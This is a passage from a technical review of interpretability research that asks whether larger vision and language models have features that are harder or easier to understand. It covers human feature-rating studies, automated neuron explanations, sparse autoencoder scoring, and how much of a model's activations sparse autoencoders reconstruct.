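The result for descriptions is more robust than the result for clicks. ViT-B stayed ahead of the foundation models with all seven image-and-text models that the researchers used to score plausibility. But when they rescored the clicks using heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S.

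Scores on the clicking task aren't perfectly comparable across networks either, because the expected score from random clicking depends on how activity is spread over the image. If activity is below average in a share *m* of the image, a random click lands there with probability *m* and scores 25 on average. Otherwise it scores 75 on average, so the expected score is 75 − 50*m*. This is 50 when *m* is one half but 40 when *m* is 70%, as it might be for a feature confined to a small part of the image.

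Participants may have used a shortcut here too. Always clicking on the main object would work well for features that respond to main objects, and networks trained to name objects may have more of these features. The instructions warned participants that the feature might be something else. Repeating the task with uninformative examples, as Colin and colleagues did for the forced-choice test, would show how much the shortcut contributes to participants' scores.

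### What distinguished the clearer networks

Networks with focal features, meaning features active only in small regions, were easier to understand. The correlation between this property and the scores was 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Viewers can identify a feature more easily when it is active only on a wheel or a patch of fur than when they have to guess what a large area has in common. The scoring of clicks can't have produced this result, because it gives focal features slightly lower scores for clicks of the same quality.

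The 2023 experiment looked for a similar pattern within each convolutional network, but units with more sharply localised activity were no easier to understand. Both results could be true, because the 2023 experiment compared units within a network, while the later one compared the average features of six networks. But those six networks differ in many ways, and focal features may only accompany whatever makes a network easier to understand. DINOv3 provides weak evidence that focal features themselves matter. Its training encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher on localizability than DINOv2, though the two also differ in other ways.

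Clearer networks also matched people's judgements about broad categories more closely, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. This agreement had correlations of about 0.85 with the three scores on one set of judgements, but the correlations were weaker and not significant on another. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, was not significantly related to any score.

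Performance at labelling images, dividing them into regions, or telling which parts belong to the same object did not correlate significantly with interpretability either. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations for labelling and dividing images were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. They are at least as consistent with the 2024 finding that more accurate networks are less clear as with no relationship, and they don't support the idea that clarity improves with capability.

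Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This would match the fall at the far right of Olah's curve. But their data fit a simpler explanation, that these models' features are more diffuse and mix an object with its surroundings. A diffuse feature may be hard to describe but still possible for people to understand.

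### The one comparison of size

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair of networks that differ mainly in size. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters, and it scored 5.7 points higher on localizability and slightly higher on agreement, with no difference in plausibility. This modestly favours the larger network, but the SAEs differed too. Each SAE had ten times as many features as its network's layer has dimensions, or 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for ViT-B. Some of the improvement could come from the larger SAE, and a single pair of networks can't establish a trend. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist or reverse at larger sizes.

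They also examined only the last layer of each network, which could be misleading if scale changes where the clear features are. In the 2023 experiment, later layers were clearer than earlier ones in the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, but the difference was much smaller in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues took this to mean that large datasets might make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear. If so, a study of only the last layers would miss the decline in earlier ones.

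The largest network in any of these human experiments had about 89 million parameters, and many language models have a thousand times more. Language models are also harder to test this way, because participants would have to read passages of text instead of glancing at photographs.

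## Machine-written explanations of neurons, scored across model sizes

In studies of language models, researchers have mostly replaced the human participant with another language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write and test a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also applied the method to models of different sizes.

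### How an explanation gets its score

In this method, an *explainer model* writes explanations of the neurons in a *subject model*, and a simulator tests the explanations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through the subject model and gave the explainer the 20 that activated a neuron most, with the neuron's activation on each token. The explainer replied with a short phrase. The simulator then received this phrase and some excerpts without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The *explanation score* is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

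Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and one excerpt has six tokens:

| Token | See | you | on | Tuesday | or | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The real activations average 2 and the predictions average 3. Multiplying each token's two differences from these averages and adding up the products gives 63. The squared differences add up to 50 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions, so the score is 63/√(50 × 108), or about 0.86.

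If the neuron were inactive on "Friday", the score would still be 0.60, even though the explanation would be wrong about one of the two days. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, objects that this kind of scoring therefore favours broad explanations. A simulator could score well by predicting activity on every "stop", even if the neuron responds to the word only in certain contexts.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts might not activate a given neuron at all. For this reason, the researchers often scored explanations on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts. They also tested explanations more directly by replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the subject model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

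### The fall in scores with size

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, and OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of them had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers. They also fell as the subject model grew, and Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet". Stronger explainer models raised the scores, though slowly, and even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of human contractors. Some of the low scores were therefore due to poor explanations rather than to the neurons themselves.

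The fall in scores with model size is the most direct evidence so far that larger language models are harder to understand, but it has several possible causes. Neurons in a larger model may respond to more unrelated things, so that no single phrase fits. They may respond to a word only in particular contexts, which may not be clear from 20 excerpts. They may represent something that takes a paragraph to describe or, as OpenAI suggests, a concept that people don't understand or have words for. The last possibility would match the far right of Olah's curve but is unlikely to explain many of the low scores in GPT-2 XL, which is well below human level at most tasks.

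OpenAI guessed that larger models score worse because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, so more of their neurons are far from the input. If so, larger models would still be harder to understand, but because of their depth rather than their number of parameters.

It is also possible that the features of larger models are clear but that superposition makes neurons the wrong place to look for them.

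### Directions and features instead of neurons

Bills and colleagues searched for directions that are easier to explain than individual neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had the explainer describe it, and had the simulator predict its activations from the description. They then adjusted the direction to correlate better with those fixed predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. So a layer whose neurons are badly explained can still contain directions that a short phrase describes well. But the search optimised the score, so the result doesn't show that the model uses these directions or that they account for much of what the layer does.

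SAEs are a fairer test because they find directions without using explanation scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with neurons in two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It used *fuzzing*, a test that takes less compute, in which a language model reads an explanation and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Guessing would score 0.5, and explanations assigned at random scored 0.51.

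| Unit explained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, largest dictionary | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Neurons, 256 most active per token | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Explanations of Llama's neurons scored barely better than random explanations, but its SAE features scored higher than Gemma's. Which of the two models ranks as more understandable would therefore depend on whether neurons or features were used. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found an even wider gap between features and neurons with another measure, on which features scored about 0.6 and neurons about a quarter of that.

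The features also do not become harder to explain in later layers. In Gemma, Paulo and colleagues found that scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. The decline in scores with depth in GPT-2 XL may therefore be specific to neurons. If depth caused the decline with model size, that decline may also be specific to neurons.

Paulo and colleagues also found that better explainers help only up to a point. Llama 3.1 8B wrote explanations with a median fuzzing score of 0.70, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.76. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger commercial model, scored 0.75, the same as human explanations. If the explainer's ability were still the main limit, Claude should have done better than Llama 70B. But the researchers had tuned their instructions for Llama, and both explainers date from 2024. When they used simulation scoring instead, human explanations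 scored 0.36 and Claude's scored 0.30, though on only 100 features.

Researchers can also keep the neuron as the unit and allow it several explanations. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had GPT-4o draft explanations of a neuron and split them into single conditions, and then used a clustering algorithm to group conditions with similar meanings. GPT-4o then rewrote the explanation for each group up to five times, using the score as feedback. The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 compared with the same method without it. The researchers applied it to four layers in each of three models:

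| Model | Meanings per neuron | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.39–0.52 |

The largest model has the most meanings per neuron and the lowest scores, as expected if polysemantic neurons cause scores to fall with size. But the three models come from different developers, and Qwen has about as many meanings per neuron as Gemma despite having nearly twice as many parameters. The count may also be a poor measure of how polysemantic a neuron is. One Llama neuron's three "meanings" were the town of Rolla, towns known for notable institutions or events, and towns in general. Another neuron had six, all related to computer code. These look more like several descriptions of one idea than like unrelated ideas such as cat faces and car fronts.

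### Several sizes of one family

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a much cleaner comparison of sizes. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which share a design and training data. For each size, they trained SAEs on several layers and scored 100 features per SAE with fuzzing. The scores rose with model size, the opposite of what Bills and colleagues found for neurons.

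However, the scores rose in untrained models too. The researchers ran the same tests on copies of each model with the weights replaced by random numbers. These copies can't have learned any concepts, yet in many settings their features scored about as well as those of the trained models. The trained models had a clear advantage at the smallest sizes, but it narrowed as the models grew. The scores dropped to near chance only when the researchers fed a model fresh random noise in place of each token.

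A random network can score well because the words in its input are already distinct, and most of them are rare. The network scrambles the input but leaves traces of individual tokens, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can pick out. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, and an explanation such as "the word *Tuesday*" is easy to write and test.

Heap and colleagues suspect that the scores rose with model size because the SAEs grew too. Each SAE's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the model's activation vectors have dimensions, so it grew eightfold, from about 33,000 entries for the smallest model to 262,000 for the largest. With more entries, each can cover something more specific. Paulo and colleagues measured this effect in a single model, Gemma 2 9B. The median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 when the dictionary grew by the same factor,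 from 16,000 to 131,000 entries.

The test is also easier when features are more specific. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so random excerpts in which a feature is inactive rarely contain anything like what activates it. An explanation that gives the right word but the wrong context will pass, because the word probably won't appear in the random excerpts. As dictionaries grow and features become rarer, scores could rise even if the explanations get no better.

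Two papers add smaller comparisons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scored explanations of 100 neurons in each of several models. In ordinary models, the average score rose from 0.565 to 0.605 when the model was four times as wide and to 0.667 when it was 32 times as wide, where 0.5 is chance. So neurons can become easier to explain as a model widens, as expected if extra room reduces superposition. But at the greatest width, forcing most neurons to stay inactive raised the average to 0.866, a larger gain than widening had produced. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compared SAE features in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Explanations were markedly worse in the middle layers of both, and scores varied much more between layers in the larger model. The paper examined only three layers of that model, so some of the variation could come from the choice of layers.

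Comparing scores from different papers is an unreliable way to look for a trend. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text, the sample of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the explanations, and found that such choices changed scores more than SAE size did.

### What a high score can miss

Even within one study, the score partly reflects how the researchers chose the excerpts. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's data, for which GPT-4's simulations averaged a score of 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's most activating excerpts first. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts scored 0.227. A predictor given each excerpt's average activation, but no information about individual tokens, scored 0.288.

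The simulator had no such information about the order, so this result doesn't mean that explanations are worthless. On ordinary text, another model that Chen tested scored 0.331 with the real explanations of SAE features and 0.013 with shuffled ones. But the earlier result does mean that a score depends on how a neuron's activity is distributed. If neurons in larger models tend to be active on isolated tokens rather than throughout a passage, recognising the right passages will raise the score less, and scores could fall without the explanations getting worse.

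Fuzzing can also have shortcuts. In tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, excerpts were usually centred on the most active token. In Chen's reconstruction, a rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838. The scorers Paulo and colleagues used probably didn't rely on a similar shortcut, or random explanations would have scored well above 0.51.

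Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a sample of 300 from the about 1,700 OpenAI explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each, they generated sentences containing things the explanation covered, and searched a large body of text for other things that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of what their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of what activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

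Such errors are easy to miss with ten excerpts, five of them random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation also covers "2001", which appears in one excerpt in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001" is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

Even perfectly predicting when a neuron is active would not show what it does. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether neurons have the effects their explanations suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests on groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those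 with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen directly by which words activate them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected, and concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit for explaining what a model does.

Some parts of a network may be easier to explain by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. When they had a language model explain features by how they change the output, features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better than features with good ones. They argue that a feature's effect on the next word may stay easy to describe even in highly capable models. Explaining when the feature is active gets harder as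 the model's computation becomes more sophisticated, because the explanation has to approximate all the computation that leads up to the feature. Neurons in large models could therefore score low partly because their explanations are tested only on inputs, though nobody has yet made the same comparison across model sizes for explanations of effects.

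## Whether features in larger language models are more abstract

Even random networks have features that are easy to explain, so abstraction is a better sign of good concepts than a high explanation score. A feature is abstract if it responds to an idea however the idea is expressed. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is less abstract than one that also responds to the French "pont" and to a photograph of a bridge. If Olah is right that stronger models form concepts closer to human ones, abstract features should become more common as language models improve.

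### How researchers train and read a sparse autoencoder

For each vector of activations *x*, an SAE computes an activation *f* for every entry in its dictionary, replacing negative values with zero. It then multiplies each entry's direction *d*, a vector of length 1, by the entry's activation, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector. The training procedure adjusts *b*, the directions and the weights that compute the activations, in order to minimise the average of

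‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, which keeps most entries at zero on any one token. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Suppose *x* contains one direction at strength *a* and the SAE has an entry for it. Setting that entry to *f* gives a loss of (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest when *f* = *a* − λ/2, so the SAE misses any direction weaker than λ/2.

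The penalty also affects how specific the features are. Suppose a model represents the word "the" and the topic of mathematics as two perpendicular directions, and both have strength 10 on some token. With two separate entries, the penalty would be 20λ. A single entry for "the" in mathematical text, pointing halfway between them, could reproduce the same activations at a strength of √200, with a penalty of only about 14λ. Training can therefore fill spare dictionary entries with narrow combinations even when the model has only the two general features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger SAEs may learn such combinations as well as concepts that smaller SAEs missed, so how abstract a feature looks depends partly on the SAE.

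Training doesn't label the entries, so a researcher reads passages that activate an entry, guesses what they have in common, and checks the guess on other passages. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had one of their team score features and neurons without knowing which were which. A polysemantic neuron often looks clear from its strongest examples, so the researchers divided each unit's range of activation into 11 intervals and scored the intervals separately. The scorer considered how confident they were in the explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the passages and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis.

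### A one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, mainly using a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Another responds to DNA sequences written as strings of A, C, G and T. Many respond to a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical prose. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the".

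Three less obvious features respond to base64, a scheme for writing computer data as letters and digits. One responds mainly to the letters and another mainly to the digits. The researchers had to decode the strings to discover that the third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. All three still concern the form of the text rather than anything in the world.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text.

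Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It activates on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers strengthened it while the model read correct code, the model made up an error message. A third feature responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. Strengthening it made the model answer 3 when asked for the output of code that multiplied 1 by 2.

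Anthropic called the one-layer model's features "rather superficial" and wrote that the depth and abstraction of Sonnet's features reflect its advanced capabilities. Sonnet is more capable, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that size made the difference. The one-layer model learned only from text, so it could not develop a feature for photographs. It also has no middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract features and therefore looked in Sonnet. A one-layer model might have superficial features however wide it was.

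The larger dictionaries also gave the researchers more features to choose from. Suppose one feature in 100,000 is strikingly abstract in both models. A dictionary of 4,096 features would have about a 4% chance of containing one. The largest Sonnet dictionary, in which about 12 million features were ever active, would contain about 120. Picking the best examples from each dictionary would then make Sonnet's features look far more abstract, even though the share of abstract features was the same in both models.

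Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples because they had straightforward interpretations. Their simpler code features sometimes carried over from Python to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. They present the code-error feature as unusual, the only one they had found that spanned many programming languages.

### The same paragraphs in three languages

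Lindsey and colleagues made the most direct comparison of abstraction across model sizes, without relying on hand-picked examples. They took paragraphs on diverse topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer and each pair of languages, they counted the features that were active somewhere in both versions and divided by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 1,000 features and 500 are the same, the overlap is 500/1,500, or one third. They repeated this for unrelated paragraphs to measure how much overlap would occur anyway.

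Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, as expected, since the model reads and writes particular tokens there. Features in the middle layers were shared more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Overlap in these pairs is stronger evidence of abstraction than overlap between English and French, which share many spellings, so a feature for a string of letters could be active in both.

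According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the share of features common to several languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The summary doesn't include the smaller model's name or which layers were measured, so it's hard to estimate how quickly the share rises with model size.

Haiku also uses its shared features. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they suppressed the features for antonyms and switched on features for synonyms found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question was in. But many of the shared features affected English output more strongly than output in other languages.

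But the overlap could have risen for reasons other than size. Haiku may have been trained on more Chinese, or on a better mixture of languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different language mixtures in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They too found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers. Training both a small and a large model on each mixture would separate the effect of size from that of the data.

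Overlap also depends on how reliably the dictionary detects a concept. Suppose a model represents an idea identically in two languages, but the dictionary's feature for it is active in each version only with probability *q*, independently. It is active in both with probability *q*² and in at least one with probability 2*q* − *q*², so the expected overlap is about

*q*²/(2*q* − *q*²) = *q*/(2 − *q*).

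The overlap is 0.33 when *q* is 50% and 0.67 when *q* is 80%, so better detection could double it without any change in the model's concepts.

But a larger dictionary would probably not have helped Haiku in this way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how often features respond to new text similar to the text that activates them. In Gemma 2 2B, the average rate fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to 1 million features. If Haiku had the larger dictionary, this effect would have lowered its overlap, so the real difference between the models could be greater than measured.

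### Several sizes of one family

Researchers have begun to compare models of different sizes within open model families, though mostly without measuring abstraction. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) matched SAE features from Gemma 2 2B with those from Gemma 2 9B that were active on the same text. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the directions of the two sets of matched features lined up. The score peaked at 0.73 between layers near the middle of each model and was about 0.35 for early layers, while randomly matched features scored below 0.04. On a stricter measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, the peak was 0.22.

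Lindsey and colleagues found that language-independent features are also most common in the middle layers. Most of the 9B model's abstract features may therefore be versions of ones the 2B model already has. The matching can't establish this, because it measures how similar features are, not how abstract. A small and a large model with equally superficial features could score just as well.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It examined whether feature labels still hold when text changes language, script or wording, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The SAEs all came from the Gemma Scope 2 suite and had 16,384 features and similar sparsity. The relative effects of language, script and wording followed the same pattern at all three sizes. This gives no sign that features change in kind between 1 and 27 billion parameters,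 though labels could still hold somewhat better in larger models.

Features' abstractness may differ more between model families than between model sizes. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share of SAE features common to several languages in individual layers of several models. The share was about 90% in Gemma, but below 15% in nearly half of the 78 cases. It was similar in two Qwen models, rising steadily with depth in both. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another would therefore reveal almost nothing about the effect of size.

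### What to hold fixed

Even for models that differ only in size, a fair comparison would need to examine the same part of each network at the same relative depth, sample features at random instead of picking striking ones, and include copies with random weights as a control. Bricken and colleagues ran this control on their one-layer model. In the randomized copy, they found many features for single tokens but could make little sense of the rest. A measure of abstraction should therefore separate trained from untrained networks better than the explanation scores that Heap and colleagues tested.

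Dictionary size is harder to control for, because a dictionary of the same size might capture only the most general features of a larger model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that small dictionaries tend to capture coarse features that are active in many settings, while the extra entries in larger ones capture more specific concepts. In Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. A larger model's features could therefore look more abstract than they are if the dictionary stays the same size, or more concrete than they are if it grows.

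*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that larger SAEs keep about as many coarse features as smaller ones and add a longer tail of specific ones. Researchers may therefore be able to compare models using dictionaries of different sizes if they count the abstract features in each model instead of calculating their share, which the tail would lower. They would also need to train several SAEs per model, because a feature that appears in a large model's dictionary and not in a small one's may be missing by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values, and the two shared only 30% of their features.

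Another option is to train one dictionary for all the models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this for four models from different families, each with about 1 billion parameters. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is meant to stand for the same concept in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate SAEs did. Nobody has yet used this method to compare models of different sizes. That would require training on small and large models together, because a dictionary learned from small models alone would have no entries for concepts that only large ones have. The training also pushes the models to use the same entries, which could hide real differences between them.

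### Whether abstract features are easier to verify

Bricken and colleagues could check their Arabic feature with a simple program, because the Unicode standard lists every Arabic character. The program measured how often the feature was active on other text and how often it missed Arabic. No such list exists for references to a bridge or mistakes in code. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages that activated a feature by how well they fit its label. They had more trouble measuring how often a feature misses text it should respond to, and write that this gets harder the more abstract the feature is.

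It is fairly easy to verify that a feature is abstract, but hard to find the limits of what it represents. A feature that represents a meaning should respond to translations, paraphrases and pictures, whereas one that only detects a word would not. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed such tests, so it clearly isn't tied to a particular spelling. The code-error feature also passed several, but Templeton and colleagues don't know exactly which errors it covers, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of errors.

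An abstract feature can also look meaningless at first. Lindsey and colleagues found one in Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone who saw only the passages where the feature was active would probably have called it polysemantic. If such features become more common as models grow, researchers who rely on quick inspections or short machine-written explanations will more often mistake abstract features for polysemantic ones.

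## How much of a large model remains unexplained

Even when an SAE's features are clear, together they reproduce only part of a model's activations. To measure how much the missing part matters, researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the later layers as usual. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, then goes up.

### The cost in training compute

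Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million dictionary entries on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). When they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

An older score compares the damage with what happens when researchers set the whole layer to zero:

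share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

On this measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. The two figures are compatible. Suppose the normal loss is 2.00 and substituting zeros raises it to 12.00. The SAE then adds 1.8% of that 10-point increase, or 0.18. Loss falls so slowly with compute that going from 2.18 to 2.00 could easily take ten times as much training. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the older measure. The older score also saturates early. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in an SAE's training budget raised it only from 0.995 to 0.997.

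The 10% figure is not the share of GPT-4 that researchers understand. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most of what GPT-4 does, so the reconstruction keeps much more than a tenth of its abilities. But the reconstruction also includes features that nobody understands. Gao and colleagues write that many of their features, especially in GPT-4, still respond to unrelated things. They also tried replacing the features of GPT-2 small with predictions from simple, readable token patterns. These predictions explained more of the model than a weak baseline that uses only pairs of adjacent tokens.

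The compute figure is also hard to compare across models of different sizes. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so the same rise in loss corresponds to losing a greater share of a larger model's training compute.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues compared sizes more directly by measuring reconstruction error. They used a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, ranging from about a millionth of its training compute to GPT-4 itself, and allowed each SAE 32 active entries per token. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that coverage falls with scale when the method stays the same. However, if larger models use more features at once, some of their extra error comes from the 32-entry limit.

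*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives a similar result for other families. With 8,192 dictionary entries, 32 of them active, the larger model had the greater error in six of seven pairs, all except a pair of vision transformers. The difference was tiny for Gemma 3 (0.277 with 1 billion parameters and 0.280 with 4 billion) but clear for the F2LLM language models (0.263 with 1.7 billion and 0.304 with 4 billion).

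For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of the variation in activations that an SAE misses. With 32 active entries and a dictionary of *n*, it works out at about

0.20 + 1.49/*n*^0.163.

The second term halves only when the dictionary becomes about 70 times larger, and the first never shrinks. The formula gives these shares:

| Dictionary entries | Missed with 32 active | Missed with 128 active |
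|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The lower two rows extrapolate beyond the dictionaries used for the fit, and the floor is uncertain. When Gao and colleagues fitted the error to the SAE's training compute instead, the floor was 9%. By that formula, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still miss about 15%.

### The long tail of rare concepts

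Templeton and colleagues checked whether their feature dictionaries had a feature for each London borough. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave it prompts that mentioned each borough and had it explain the five most active features. A person then judged whether any of the explanations was specific to that borough. Even with the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

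The concepts without a feature are probably those that people write about least. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live dictionary entries (those that are ever active). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live entries, which put the threshold just under one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries for the same chance.

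If Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in Sonnet refers to the largest dictionary, it includes entries that were never active, and the number of usable features is closer to 12 million.

A concept without its own feature may still be in the SAE's reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. So the 60% is the share of boroughs that have their own feature, and the SAE may preserve information about more of them.

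In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah estimated how many features the Sonnet dictionary might be missing. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Sonnet also contains information about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, there are at least a hundred times as many features to find. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

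A simple calculation shows why the last features take so many resources to learn. Suppose a model has a billion features, and the *i*th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^1.1. Suppose also that an SAE learns them in order of frequency, one per dictionary entry. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses this second assumption in a model of SAE training.

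| Features learned | Share of all features | Share of occurrences missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 13.4% |
| 10 million | 1% | 7.9% |
| 100 million | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0% |

The first 1% of features covers 92% of occurrences. Going from 1 million to 10 million features reduces the uncovered share by 5.5 percentage points, while going from 100 million to 1 billion reduces it by only 3.5 and takes 100 times as many new features. On average, each new feature in the last step covers about 1/160 as many occurrences as one in the first. Templeton and colleagues think that finding all of Sonnet's features with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

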